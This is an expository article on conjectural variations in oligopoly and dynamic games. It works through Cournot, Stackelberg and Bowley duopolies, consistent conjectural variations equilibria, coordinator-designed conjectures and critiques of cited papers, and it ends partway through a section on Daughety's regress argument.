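# Consistent conjectural variations in dynamic games and their relation to gradient-based opponent modelling

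## What is a conjectural variation, and how does it change the equilibrium?

A conjectural variation is a player's belief about how a rival will change its action when the player changes its own. The idea comes from the economics of oligopoly, where a few sellers share a market and each firm's profit depends on what the others do. A firm considering raising its output must judge whether its competitor will lower its own output, keep it the same or raise it too, and that judgement affects how much the firm produces. Economists put such beliefs into equations in the 1920s and 1930s, and later asked whether the beliefs ought to be correct and what they could mean in games that unfold over time. The same quantity, the expected change in a rival's action per unit change in one's own, also appears in machine-learning algorithms that train a player against an opponent who is also learning.

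### Games, best responses and the classic duopolies

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's actions. The payoff may be a profit to maximize or a cost to minimize, and switching between them only flips signs. A player's best response is the action that gives it the best payoff when the others' actions are fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player plays a best response, so no player can gain by changing only its own action.

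In 1838, Antoine Augustin Cournot studied the simplest oligopoly, a duopoly, in which two firms sell the same good. Each firm chooses a quantity, and the total quantity sets the price. Cournot's solution is the Nash equilibrium of that game. In the textbook accounts by William Fellner and Martin Shubik that *The Cournot–Bertrand Debate* (1992) quotes, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected to having firms choose quantities and had them choose prices instead. This change makes the price fall to cost if the goods are identical and every unit costs the same to make, because either firm can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other.

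Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 book added an order of moves. A leader commits to a quantity, and a follower sees it and plays a best response. The leader knows how the follower will respond, so it picks the point on the follower's best-response curve that maximizes its own profit. The result is the Stackelberg equilibrium. Each firm in Cournot's game treats the other's quantity as fixed, whereas Stackelberg's leader expects the follower's quantity to change with its own.

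### Bowley's missing derivative

Ten years before Stackelberg, the English statistician Arthur Bowley had already let both firms think in this way. His two-producer example in *The Mathematical Groundwork of Economics* (1924) has a price that falls with total output, p = c − k(x₁ + x₂), and a unit cost that rises with each firm's own output, at rate l₁ for the first firm. Setting the derivative of the first firm's profit to zero gives

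c − 2(k + l₁)x₁ − kx₂ − kx₁ · (dx₂/dx₁) = 0.

Without its last term, the equation is Cournot's condition. Solving it with that term requires knowing how x₂ changes with x₁, which Bowley wrote "depends on what each producer thinks the other is likely to do" (reprinted in Hollway, 1995, *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies*). Bowley did not specify what each firm believes. He expected prices to oscillate around the level at which each firm's marginal price equals the selling price, unless the firms combined to maximise their joint profit.

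The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch supplied the vocabulary in 1933. He distinguished "conjectural" coefficients or elasticities (an elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes) from elasticities of fact, which express what really happens. His essay appeared in French in a supplement to a Danish economics journal, and the University of Oslo's Frisch bibliography dates the English version to 1951.

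Stackelberg argued that in Bowley's set-up, where each firm takes the other's output to be a function of its own, the two functions cannot both hold. In the terms of his own model, both firms act as leaders and neither has a follower. Wassily Leontief's 1936 review of Stackelberg noted that both functions can hold if each firm's expectation happens to match what its competitor does. Whether to require that match became a large part of the debate that *The escape from conjectural variations* (Giocoli, 2005) traces up to 1949.

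### The equilibrium and its first-order condition

The modern definitions separate a whole belief from its slope. A conjecture is a function: for each action that player 1 might take, it gives the action that player 1 expects from player 2. The conjectural variation is the slope of that function. Tidball (2021), in *Theory of conjectural variations and its application to natural resource management*, builds the function up from the slope. Start from a benchmark pair of actions, and suppose that a player who moves a tiny distance away from its own benchmark expects the rival to move r times as far. Adding up these small expected reactions, which means solving a differential equation that starts at the benchmark, gives the expected reaction to a move of any size. When r is constant the conjecture is a straight line:

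expected y = y* + r(x − x*),

where x is the player's own action, y the rival's, and the stars mark the benchmark.

A conjectural variations equilibrium, or CVE, is a combination of actions in which each player's action is optimal given its conjecture about the others. Definitions differ on where the benchmark lies. *Exploring Duopoly Markets with Conjectural Variations* (Julien, Musy and Saïdi, 2014) places it at the equilibrium itself, so a player who does not deviate expects exactly what the rival does. The definition used in *Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne, 2025) requires only that each player optimise against its conjecture, so an equilibrium can include actions that the other players did not expect. The straight-line conjectures below all pass through the equilibrium.

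To find an equilibrium, put the conjecture into the payoff and differentiate. Write π₁(x, y) for player 1's profit and r₁ for its conjectural variation. Player 1 believes that y moves with x, so by the chain rule its profit is at a maximum only if

∂π₁/∂x + r₁ · ∂π₁/∂y = 0.

The first term is player 1's marginal profit from increasing x slightly while the rival's action stays fixed. The second is the response player 1 expects from the rival, multiplied by the effect of that response on player 1's profit. Player 2's condition is the same with the roles exchanged, and a CVE satisfies both. If both slopes are zero, the second terms vanish and the conditions are those of a Nash equilibrium. If r₁ is positive and the rival's output reduces player 1's profit, as in Cournot's market, player 1 expects less profit from expanding than a Cournot firm would, and so produces less.

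Hollway points out an ambiguity in this condition. Suppose player 1 replaces every y with its conjecture. The condition then contains only x, so player 1 chooses its output without considering what the rival actually does, and it has no reaction function. Hollway concludes that Bowley's firms expect reactions but never react, whereas Cournot's firms react but expect no reactions. Most authors avoid this problem by using only the slope of the conjecture. Possajennikov (2004), in *Evolutionary Stability of Constant Consistent Conjectures*, reasons that a player with a conjecture about only the slope must still take the rival's present action as given, so y stays in the equation as an independent variable. The reaction function then gives the x that solves the condition for each y. The two readings give the same equations at an equilibrium through which both conjectures pass, and differ only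 away from it.

One practical advantage, which Tidball stresses, is that a player can work out its best action without knowing the rival's payoff. It needs only its own payoff function and a guess at the slope of the rival's response.

### A duopoly without costs

Let two firms produce x and y at no cost and sell at the price 1 − x − y. Firm 1's profit is x(1 − x − y). Its own marginal profit is 1 − 2x − y, and an extra unit from the rival lowers its profit by x. With a conjectural variation of r, the first-order condition is

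1 − 2x − y − rx = 0, which gives the reaction function x = (1 − y)/(2 + r).

If both firms hold the same r, they produce the same amount, and setting y = x gives x = 1/(3 + r). The price is then (1 + r)/(3 + r) and each firm earns (1 + r)/(3 + r)².

| Conjectural variation r | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Outcome it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | Perfect competition |
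| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | Cournot |
| +1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | Joint monopoly |

With r = −1, each firm expects its rival to withdraw one unit for every unit it adds, so it believes its own output cannot change total output or the price. It would therefore expand without limit at any price above cost, and in equilibrium the price must equal cost, here zero, which is the competitive price. Julien and colleagues point out that when unit cost is constant, every division of the competitive output between the two firms satisfies both conditions. The equal split in the table is the symmetric case.

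Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, warns against treating r = −1 as a description of perfect competition, even though it gives the same output. A small wheat farmer correctly assumes that he is too small to matter, which is a conjecture of zero in a market with very many sellers. A conjecture of −1 would mean that he expects other farmers to plant less because he plants more.

With r = 0, neither firm expects a reaction, and the result is the Cournot equilibrium. With r = +1, each firm expects the other to copy it exactly. Firm 1 then believes that producing x will bring a total of 2x to market, so it maximises x(1 − 2x), which is half the profit of a monopolist selling 2x. Each firm chooses 1/4, so together they sell the monopoly output of 1/2 without any agreement or threat. Rasmusen notes that with n identical firms, the cartel outcome requires each firm to expect the others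 to add a total of n − 1 units for each extra unit it produces.

The monopoly row also shows how a CVE differs from a Nash equilibrium. At outputs of 1/4 each, firm 1 earns 0.125. If it raised its output to 3/8 while firm 2 stayed at 1/4, it would earn about 0.141. It doesn't because it expects firm 2 to raise its output to 3/8 as well, which would cut firm 1's profit to about 0.094. The equilibrium depends entirely on this expected response, although neither firm raises its output in equilibrium.

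Firms may also hold different conjectures. In the Stackelberg game with the same demand, the follower's best response is (1 − x)/2, so the leader maximises x(1 − x)/2 and produces 1/2, and the follower produces 1/4. Julien and colleagues get the same outcome when the firms choose simultaneously by giving the leader a conjecture of −1/2, the true slope of the follower's response, and the follower a conjecture of zero. If both firms hold −1/2, each produces 2/5, the price drops to 1/5 and each earns 0.08, less than under Cournot. Stackelberg attributed this case, in which both firms act as leaders, to Bowley.

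For unequal conjectures r₁ and r₂, the general formula of Julien and colleagues gives firm 1 an output of (1 + r₂)/[(2 + r₁)(2 + r₂) − 1]. They add that a firm's profit falls with its own conjecture and rises with its rival's. Their profit formula confirms the claim about the rival's conjecture, but the claim about the firm's own conjecture fails for strongly negative values. Against a Cournot rival, the profit of a firm with conjecture r rises from 0 at r = −1 to 1/8 at r = −1/2, then falls to 1/9 at r = 0.

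### Almost any outcome is an equilibrium

So far the conjectures have come first and the outcome has followed. The same condition also works backwards. Pick any pair of outputs and solve firm 1's condition for the slope:

r₁ = −(∂π₁/∂x) / (∂π₁/∂y).

Possajennikov states this for two-player games, provided that the rival's action affects the player's payoff at the chosen point. In the zero-cost duopoly it reduces to r₁ = (price ÷ x) − 1. For example, if firm 1 produces 0.1 and firm 2 produces 0.6, the price is 0.3, so firm 1 must hold a conjecture of +2 and firm 2 one of −1/2. Substituting these conjectures into the general formula gives the outputs 0.1 and 0.6 again.

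A first-order condition can also hold at a minimum, so we need to check the second derivative. Under a straight-line conjecture, the second derivative of firm 1's profit is −2(1 + r₁). This is negative when r₁ > −1, which by the formula just given is equivalent to the price being positive. Every pair of positive outputs that gives a positive price is therefore a CVE for some pair of constant conjectures. Pairs that give a price of exactly zero are also CVEs, but only weakly, because each firm is then indifferent between all its outputs.

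The exceptions are boundary outcomes, such as the one in which firm 1 sells nothing and firm 2 sells the monopoly quantity. This is not a CVE for any finite slope, because firm 1 could sell a small amount at a price close to 1/2 and, with so little output, would lose almost nothing from firm 2's response. The outcome is only approached in the limit, as firm 1's conjectured slope grows without bound.

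Tidball lists as one of the main objections to the concept that it cannot fail a test, because a suitable choice of conjectures can account for every observation. Morri, Le Cadre and Brotcorne likewise treat the multiplicity as a basic property of the definition. The objection is correct for a single observation, because one price and one pair of outputs determine r₁ and r₂ exactly and leave no data to test the theory.

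Several observations can contradict the model if we assume that conjectures stay constant. Let the price be a − x − y, where a varies from year to year. A constant r shared by both firms then implies that price divided by a firm's output equals 1 + r every year, whatever the value of a. Rasmusen defends conjectural variations on similar practical grounds, using the example of a small oil producer such as Britain facing the OPEC cartel. A value of −1 would mean that OPEC cuts output by as much as Britain adds, +1 that it matches the increase, and +10 that it adds ten times as much. One can estimate the actual response without knowing the right theory of OPEC, but the estimate only describes a regularity in the data. Rasmusen also says that the beliefs come from outside the model, so the model gives no reason to expect one value over another. The usual remedy is to require that conjectures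 be correct, at least in slope.

### Designing conjectures to reach a chosen outcome

The freedom to choose conjectures makes the concept a poor predictor, but it can be useful to someone who wants to bring about a particular outcome. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*, Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) consider a coordinator with its own objective, such as the sum of all payoffs, who chooses the conjectures and gives them to the players. Each player then optimises as if every rival's action were a function of its own, so a game among N players splits into N separate problems that the players can solve in parallel.

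In the centralised version, the coordinator searches jointly over actions and conjecture parameters to optimise its objective, subject to each player's first-order condition holding and each conjecture giving the rival's true action at the target. With straight-line conjectures, this is the backwards calculation from the duopoly, where the slope makes the target optimal and the intercept makes the line pass through it.

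The paper calls agreement between expected and actual actions "first order consistency". It also defines a weaker "zero-th order" version, in which only the expected payoff has to be right, and a "second order" version, in which the slope of the conjecture equals the slope of the rival's best response. Only the slope condition corresponds to what economists usually mean by a consistent conjecture, and the main results do not use it.

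In the formal model, a player acts on the conjecture the coordinator has chosen because the coordinator absorbs the difference between the player's real payoff and the payoff the conjecture implies. The player is therefore paid as though the conjecture were true. In the duopoly, a firm that left the monopoly outcome for an output of 3/8 would earn about 0.141 before the transfer, but its conjecture implies 0.094, so the coordinator would take the difference of 0.047. The transfer resembles a tax on deviations, but at the target the two payoffs are equal and no money changes hands. If the coordinator announces the conjecture without making the transfer, the target lasts only while the players believe the conjecture.

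Morri and colleagues prove two main theorems. The first is that the coordinator's problem has a solution if the objectives satisfy smoothness and growth conditions and the family of conjectures is flexible enough to match any required action and slope. These assumptions are inconsistent as written. One confines the conjecture parameters to a closed and bounded set, while another requires the conjectures to reach every action on an unbounded line, which a continuous family with bounded parameters cannot do. Limiting the required actions and slopes to a bounded range would remove the conflict. The two-player examples do not depend on the theorem, since one can solve for their slopes and intercepts directly.

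The second theorem shows that the target is optimal for every player if, once the conjectures they receive are substituted into their payoffs, every point of zero slope is a global optimum (pseudo-convexity, when players minimise costs). The original game need not have this property. For instance, −xy has no minimum, but substituting the conjecture y = −x gives x², which has a minimum at zero.

The target output may not be the only optimal one, though. Suppose the coordinator of the zero-cost duopoly wanted the competitive outputs of 1/2 each. The conjecture that supports them has slope −1. Under this conjecture, a firm expects zero profit at every output, so it is indifferent between the target and any other output.

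Players need to trust the coordinator less in a decentralised version. The coordinator finds the target but tells each player only the payoff it would receive there. Each player then looks for an action and a conjecture that satisfy its first-order condition and yield that payoff. The paper extends the existence result to this version, but it proves only for the centralised version that players end up at the intended actions. The coordinator still has to know the players' payoff functions to compute the payoffs it announces. Morri and colleagues leave open how a coordinator without that knowledge could set the targets.

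The first of their four test games is a tragedy of the commons. Two players draw x₁ and x₂ from a stock K, and each has the payoff ln(xᵢ) + ln(K − x₁ − x₂). At the Nash equilibrium each takes K/3, although both would be better off if each took K/4. Under the designed conjecture, which has intercept 0 and slope 1, each player expects the other to take the same amount as they do, and both take K/4. When K = 1, the payoff is the logarithm of profit in the zero-cost duopoly, so this is the same change as from the Cournot row of the table to the monopoly row.

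The next game comes from Geert Jan Olsder, who built it to show that an equilibrium with consistent conjectures can give both players more than the Nash equilibrium does. The payoffs are (x₁ − 84)(−12.5x₁ + 21x₂ + 756) for player 1 and (x₂ − 50)(24x₁ − 50x₂ + 560) for player 2. The coordinator aims for the largest total payoff and reaches it with conjectures with slopes of 0.556 for player 1 and 1.996 for player 2.

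The printed figures contain an error. All three equilibrium points are for a game with 25x₁ in player 2's payoff, but the paper uses 24x₁ to compute player 2's payoffs and the slope of its conjecture. Using 25x₁ throughout changes player 2's payoffs considerably and lowers the slope to about 1.80, but it doesn't change either player's ranking of the outcomes.

| Outcome in Olsder's game | Actions (x₁, x₂) | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff as printed | Player 2's payoff with 25x₁ |
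|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 123.98, 61.6 | 19,984 | 5,284 | about 6,720 |
| Consistent conjectures | 164.4, 81 | 32,321 | 14,124 | about 19,220 |
| Designed conjectures (largest total) | 300.04, 150.98 | 38,040 | 21,404 | about 51,700 |

A larger test has between 2 and 50 players, who share a target for their average action and each have a private cost for their own action. When the players are identical, the designed conjectures gave a better result than the Nash equilibrium at every group size. The centralised methods did best with up to 15 players, and the decentralised method did best with 20 or more. When the players differ, the decentralised method did best with 15 or more, and the centralised methods found no solution in some of the largest cases.

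The paper reports only which method won, on one set of parameters for each number of players, so the size of the gains is unknown. Because actions cannot go below zero, the unequal game has a Nash equilibrium at the corner, where the player who wants the highest average supplies all of it and the rest choose zero. The paper says the game has none, and counts it as a success that designed conjectures produce one, but its argument rules out only equilibria in which every player's action is positive.

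The last test is a zero-sum game in which player 1 receives (x₁ − a)(x₂ − b) and player 2 loses the same amount. The only equilibrium is (a, b), and ordinary gradient methods have trouble reaching it. Requiring expected and actual actions to agree is not enough here, because at (a, b) this allows conjectures of any slope, including some that make a player's expected payoff grow without limit as the player moves away. Morri and colleagues add their slope condition and get slopes of −1 for player 1 and +1 for player 2. Strictly, that condition assumes a unique best response, which a payoff linear in the player's own action does not provide. The two slopes work because they turn the expected payoffs into −(x₁ − a)² and −(x₂ − b)², which have single peaks at x₁ = a and x₂ = b.

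Gradient ascent on these expected payoffs converged very fast in a 1,000-step comparison with five other methods. One of the five was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 algorithm that differentiates through the opponent's predicted learning step. The comparison was uneven because writing down the intercepts of the conjectures requires already knowing a and b, the point that the other five methods have to find.

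## When is a conjecture consistent with how rivals respond?

The requirement that conjectures be correct goes back to Leontief's 1936 reply to Stackelberg. Leontief called the case in which two would-be leaders are right about each other "not very probable, but nevertheless theoretically significant" (quoted in Hollway).

Economists overlooked the remark for decades, but the idea reappeared in papers by Frank Hahn in 1977 and 1978 and by Laitner in 1980. Hollway suggests that the spread of rational expectations had made economists more receptive to it. Rational expectations is the assumption that people's forecasts match the predictions of the model they are in. Later authors usually take their definition from *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures* (Bresnahan, 1981). *Oligopoly and Consistent Conjectural Variations* (Perry, 1982) applied the requirement to markets with more than two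 firms and to markets that firms can enter freely.

### Levels, slopes and whole functions

A conjecture can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose both firms in the zero-cost duopoly try to lead, each believing that the other will respond to its output x with the Cournot best response, (1 − x)/2. Each then produces 1/2 and expects the other to produce 1/4, so both are wrong about the other's output level.

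If both firms keep the slope of −1/2 but shift the line until expected and actual outputs agree, each produces 2/5, as in the earlier calculation, and correctly predicts the other's output. But the slope is still wrong. The reaction function in this market, (1 − y)/(2 + r), has a slope of −1/(2 + r), which is −2/3 when r = −1/2. Each firm would therefore respond to an extra unit from its rival by cutting two-thirds of a unit, not half. A firm cannot fix its conjecture by working out its rival's Cournot response, because the rival's actual response depends on the rival's own conjecture, so both conjectures have to be correct together.

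To define this formally, let c₂(x) be the output that firm 1 expects from firm 2, and c₁(y) the output that firm 2 expects from firm 1. Let R₁(y) and R₂(x) be the firms' reaction functions, each worked out from that firm's own conjecture. A consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, or CCVE, is a pair of actions (x*, y*) and a pair of conjectures that satisfy three conditions:

1. Optimality: x* maximises π₁(x, c₂(x)), and y* maximises π₂(c₁(y), y).
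2. Equal levels: c₂(x*) = y* and c₁(y*) = x*.
3. Equal slopes: c₂′(x) = R₂′(x) for every x within some small distance of x*, and c₁′(y) = R₁′(y) for every y within some small distance of y*.

Together, the second and third conditions make each conjecture coincide with the rival's reaction function throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Possajennikov attributes this strong form to Bresnahan and calls a conjecture "weakly consistent" if the slopes match only at the equilibrium point. The two forms are equivalent when the conjecture and the reaction function are both straight lines. Morri and colleagues' paper on Stackelberg games includes the first and third conditions but omits the second. Read literally, their definition allows a conjecture that runs parallel to the reaction function but is wrong about the rival's output everywhere.

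Calderone, Chasnov and colleagues (2023), by contrast, give a formal definition with only the first two conditions in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this definition when each player expects the other to choose its Nash action no matter what. These constant conjectures correctly predict the other player's equilibrium action, and the best response to them is the Nash action. In the zero-cost duopoly, each firm expects the other to produce 1/3 and produces 1/3 itself. But the conjectured slope is zero and the reaction function has a slope of −1/2, so the Cournot equilibrium fails the third condition.

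The same paper then credits a stricter condition to *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, the textbook by Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder. Player 1's first-order condition must hold all along the curve that player 2 expects player 1 to follow:

∂π₁/∂x + c₂′(x) · ∂π₁/∂y = 0 at every point where x = c₁(y),

and the same must be true for player 2 with the roles exchanged. Each conjecture is then also the other player's actual reaction function. Calderone and colleagues describe the two definitions as equivalent when costs are jointly strictly convex (bowl-shaped in both actions together), but flat conjectures provide a counterexample. If each player has the cost x² + xy + y², the Nash equilibrium is (0, 0), and it satisfies the first definition. With flat conjectures, the condition on whole functions reduces to y = 0 for every y, which is impossible. The paper's later results rely on the stricter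 condition.

Hollway compares conjectures with how firms' outputs move together when demand or costs shift and all firms adjust. He does this because, on his reading of Bowley, firms have no reaction functions, so there is no response to one rival's move that a conjecture could match. If demand rises, two identical firms expand by the same amount, so the only slope that matches a demand shift is +1, the monopoly conjecture. The usual definition holds demand and costs fixed and varies one firm's output, and it leads to much more competitive outcomes in the same market.

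Tidball points out that the consistency requirement removes one practical advantage of conjectures, because a player now has to know the rival's payoff.

### A duopoly with rising marginal cost

Keep the price at 1 − x − y, but let a firm that produces x pay a cost of ax², so that each further unit costs more than the last. Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, solve this model with the cost written as (c/2)x², which makes their c equal to 2a. Firm 1's first-order condition is

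1 − (2 + r + 2a)x − y = 0, so x = (1 − y)/(2 + r + 2a).

The slope of this reaction function is −1/(2 + r + 2a). If both firms hold the same conjecture, it is consistent when

r = −1/(2 + r + 2a), or r² + 2(1 + a)r + 1 = 0.

The two roots are r = −(1 + a) ± √(a² + 2a).

Only the root with the plus sign describes firms that maximise profit. Under a straight-line conjecture, the second derivative of a firm's expected profit is −2(1 + a + r). At the plus root this equals −2√(a² + 2a), which is negative, so the firm's expected profit is at a maximum. At the minus root it equals 2√(a² + 2a), so expected profit would be at a minimum. With a = 1, for example, the minus root is about −3.73, and each firm would produce 0.79 at a price of −0.58.

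| Cost parameter a | Consistent conjecture r | Output of each firm | Cournot output | Price-taking output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | −0.642 | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.455 |
| 1 | −0.268 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 5 | −0.084 | 0.0774 | 0.0769 | 0.0833 |

When a = 0, the consistent conjecture is −1, so two firms are enough to bring the price down to cost. As before, this equilibrium is weak, and the table shows the equal division of output.

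Rising marginal cost makes it expensive for a firm to change its output, so rivals respond less and the consistent conjecture moves towards zero. With a = 1, it is −2 + √3, or about −0.268. Each firm produces slightly more than under Cournot and earns slightly less, 0.077 compared with 0.080. Dixon likewise concludes that more flexible production makes consistent conjectures more competitive, using a model in which firms' earlier investments determine how flexible their production is.

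### More firms and free entry

Matching whole functions becomes much harder with three or more players. Kalashnikov et al., in *On the Consistency of Conjectural Variations as the Solution*, point out that n players have n reaction functions but n(n − 1) conjectures, one for each player about each rival. They consider the matching realistic only for two players. Assuming identical firms avoids this problem, because each firm then needs only one conjecture, about the combined output of all the others.

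Perry calls a conjecture consistent if it equals the optimal response of the other firms at the equilibrium it produces. In his model with a fixed number of firms, competitive behaviour is consistent when marginal cost is constant. When marginal cost rises with output, the consistent conjecture lies between the competitive and Cournot values.

Extending the quadratic-cost example to n firms shows how the number of firms matters. Let s be the change that a firm expects in the combined output of its rivals when it adds one unit. Each firm's first-order condition is 1 − X − (1 + s + 2a)x = 0, where X is total output. If one firm adds a unit and every other firm adjusts to keep its own condition satisfied, each of the others changes its output by −1/(n + s + 2a). Consistency therefore requires

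s = −(n − 1)/(n + s + 2a).

If a = 0, the solution is s = −1 for any number of firms, as Perry found. With three or more firms there is a second root, but it again puts each firm at a profit minimum. If a = 1 and there are five firms, s is about −0.63 and total output is 0.678, compared with 0.625 under Cournot and 0.714 under price-taking. Output is therefore 60% of the way from the Cournot level to the price-taking level, compared with only 23% for two firms. As n grows, each rival's response shrinks towards zero, but the combined response approaches −1.

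Perry's last result is that only competitive behaviour is consistent once firms can enter freely and the definition of consistency accounts for entry. One way to see why is to treat the number of firms as continuous and assume they all have the same costs. Two conditions then determine the price and a typical firm's output: the firm maximises its expected profit, and that profit is zero. Neither condition depends on how much any one firm produces, so if one firm expands, the others contract or leave until the price returns to its original level. The correct conjecture is therefore −1, even if the market has room for only a few firms.

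### Olsder's example

Consistent conjectures lower profits when firms choose quantities but can raise them when firms choose prices. Possajennikov considers two firms with no costs whose products are imperfect substitutes, so that firm 1 sells A − p₁ + kp₂ at prices p₁ and p₂, with k between 0 and 1. If each firm expects the other to raise its price by r for every unit increase in the firm's own price, the reaction function has a slope of k/(2 − kr). The conjecture is consistent when this slope equals r. For k = 0.8, this gives r = 0.5 or r = 2, and the second-order condition rules out r = 2. Each firm then correctly expects the other to match half of any price increase. With A = 1, both charge 1.25 and earn 0.94, whereas at the Nash equilibrium both charge 0.83 and earn 0.69.

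Olsder's game from the previous section has the same structure. Each player's payoff is their price minus a unit cost (84 for one player and 50 for the other), multiplied by a demand that rises with the other player's price. If the coefficient is 25, as the published equilibrium points require, the consistent slopes are 5/14 for player 1's conjecture and 6/5 for player 2's. These slopes produce the consistent outcome in the earlier table, where both players earn far more than at the Nash equilibrium. A second pair, 5/6 and 14/5, also satisfies the matching equations, but it gives negative prices and puts each player at a minimum of their expected payoff.

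Both players gain from this outcome without an agreement or repeated play, even though each maximises only its own payoff. This follows from the first-order condition, in which a conjecture changes a player's incentive by r times the effect of the rival's action on the player's own payoff. In a price game both factors are positive, so each player sets a higher price than at the Nash equilibrium, which raises the rival's payoff. In a quantity game both factors are negative, so their product is still positive and each firm produces more than at the Nash equilibrium, but this lowers the rival's payoff.

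The factors can also have opposite signs. In another of Possajennikov's games, each of two players divides an endowment between private consumption and a public good, and also benefits from part of the other's contribution. A player who contributes more expects, correctly, that the other will contribute less. If a contribution is worth 80% as much to the other player as to the one who makes it, and both players weight the two goods equally, the consistent conjecture is −0.5. Each player then contributes 25% of the endowment instead of the 36% at the Nash equilibrium, and both are worse off.

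### Games with no consistent conjecture, and games with many

Some simple games have no consistent straight-line conjectures. Let each player minimise the cost x² + xy − y²/2, where x is the player's own action and y the rival's. The only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). A player with conjecture r has a reaction function with slope (r − 1)/(r + 2). Consistency requires this slope to equal r, which gives r² + r + 1 = 0, an equation with no real solution. Allowing the players different conjectures leads to the same equation. Calderone and colleagues state that games with quadratic costs need not have a CCVE. They find the slopes by solving a pair of linked equations, which become matrix equations when a player controls several actions.

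Other games have two consistent conjectures. If the cost is instead 1.5x² + xy + y² − x, the matching condition becomes r² + 5r + 1 = 0, with roots of about −0.21 and −4.79. Both roots satisfy the second-order condition because this cost is bowl-shaped in both actions together, so it has a minimum along any straight line. Both players choose about 0.296 in one equilibrium and about −0.096 in the other. In the second equilibrium, each player expects the other to respond by moving almost five times as far in the opposite direction, and given their conjectures, both would do so. Consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either equilibrium.

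A player's own action can also drop out of its first-order condition. The player then has no definite reaction function for a conjecture to match, and many conjectures may fit. Calderone and colleagues say this kind of failure produces multiple solutions in price-setting games where each firm sets a single price. They cite, among other works, Olsder's 1981 memorandum at Twente University of Technology, *A Critical Analysis of a New Equilibrium Concept*.

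Curved reaction functions create a different difficulty, because a constant conjecture can match their slope at the equilibrium but not nearby. Suppose each firm in the duopoly has the cost x³/3, so its marginal cost is x². With a constant conjecture of about −0.446, both firms produce about 0.345, and the conjecture equals the slope of the reaction function at that point. If the rival's output fell to 0.2, the slope would be about −0.422. The constant conjecture is therefore weakly consistent but fails Bresnahan's condition.

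Allowing the conjecture to curve as well makes the problem much harder, because the slope of c₂ in player 1's condition must be evaluated at c₁(y). Each unknown function is then an argument of the other's derivative. Tidball calls the resulting systems difference-differential equations and says that the few known solutions all have constant slopes. Morri and colleagues add that duopolies with quadratic marginal costs may have no consistent conjectures that are polynomials, and none that are both symmetric and analytic (expressible as power series).

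Letting conjectured slopes vary also restores much of the original freedom to find conjectures that support a chosen outcome. Possajennikov keeps slopes constant for this reason, citing work by Laitner and by Marcel Boyer and Michel Moreaux. In the zero-cost duopoly, suppose we want both firms to produce 0.3, which is less than under Cournot and gives each a profit of 0.12. The first-order condition requires a conjectured slope of 1/3 at that point. If the slope is constant, the reaction function has a slope of −3/7 and the conjecture is wrong. Suppose instead that each firm's conjectured slope falls by about 5.9 per unit increase in the rival's output. It is still 1/3 at the chosen point, so the outputs do not change, but the reaction function's slope there becomes +1/3. The conjecture is now weakly consistent, and the second-order condition also holds.

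Bresnahan published a more general definition of consistency in 1983. *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) uses a simple construction to prove that every outcome satisfies it, so in this form the requirement does not narrow down the possible outcomes as intended. The quadratic-cost duopoly has a single answer because firms' conjectured slopes must be constant as well as correct.

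## Is it rational to hold a consistent conjecture?

A consistent conjecture has the same slope as the rival's reaction function, but that alone gives a firm no reason to believe it. If both firms choose output once and simultaneously, neither can respond to the other's output, so a belief that the rival will respond is false whatever its slope.

### A response that never comes

In the duopoly with rising marginal cost from the previous section, with a = 1, both firms hold the consistent conjecture of about −0.268 and each produces 0.2113. Because they choose simultaneously, firm 2's output will be 0.2113 whatever firm 1 does. The true change in firm 2's output per unit change in firm 1's is zero, so firm 1 is wrong to expect −0.268.

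The error costs firm 1 a little profit. Its conjecture implies that if it cut its output to 0.1972, firm 2 would expand to 0.2151 and firm 1's profit would fall from 0.07735 to 0.07700. In fact, firm 2 would not change its output, and the cut would raise firm 1's profit to 0.07775. Both firms can work this out if they understand the rules of the game. The only outcome from which neither would then deviate is the Cournot equilibrium, where each produces 0.2.

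RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a report for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, calls this feature of the models "theoretically awkward". The usual defence is that the one-shot game stands in for a longer one in which firms do react, the subject of the next section.

Letting firm 2 respond within the one-shot game doesn't justify −0.268 either. Possajennikov (2015), in *Conjectural Variations in Aggregative Games*, accepts that the definition of consistency ignores every reaction after the first, and that it arguably gets the first one wrong too. If firm 1 raises its output slightly and keeps it there, firm 2 faces a fixed output, so its best response has the Cournot slope of −0.25. Firm 2 would respond by −0.268 only if it expected firm 1 to react in turn, which firm 1 will not do. If firm 1 does keep reacting, and both firms move along their reaction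 functions, their outputs return to 0.2113 and the original increase disappears, so −0.268 is not the response to a lasting change in this case either.

### Daughety, Makowski and Lindh

Andrew Daughety objected to assuming a conjecture because no existing model explained how firms came to hold one. *Reconsidering Cournot* (Daughety, 1985) instead derives the conjecture from an infinite regress, in which firm 1's output depends on what it expects from firm 2, which depends on what it thinks firm 2 expects from firm 1, and so on. Daughety looks for a rational expectations equilibrium of this model and concludes that the Cournot equilibrium is consistent after all, for two or more firms.

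A simplified regress, which is not Daughety's own model, shows how this can happen. With a = 1, the best response to a known output y is (1 − y)/4. If the regress starts far down the chain with a guess of zero, the successive best responses are 0.25, 0.1875, 0.2031 and 0.1992, which approach the Cournot output of 0.2. Any other starting guess leads to the same output because each step shrinks the error to a quarter of its size. Firm 1's forecast of firm 2's output comes entirely from this reasoning, so changing the output that firm 1 actually chooses doesn't change the forecast, and the conjectural variation is zero.

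This conflicts with the previous section, where the Cournot equilibrium failed the test of equal slopes. Daughety blames a "compounding problem" in the earlier models. The phrase probably means that those models use expected reactions twice, first to derive each firm's reaction function and again in requiring the conjecture to match that function's slope.

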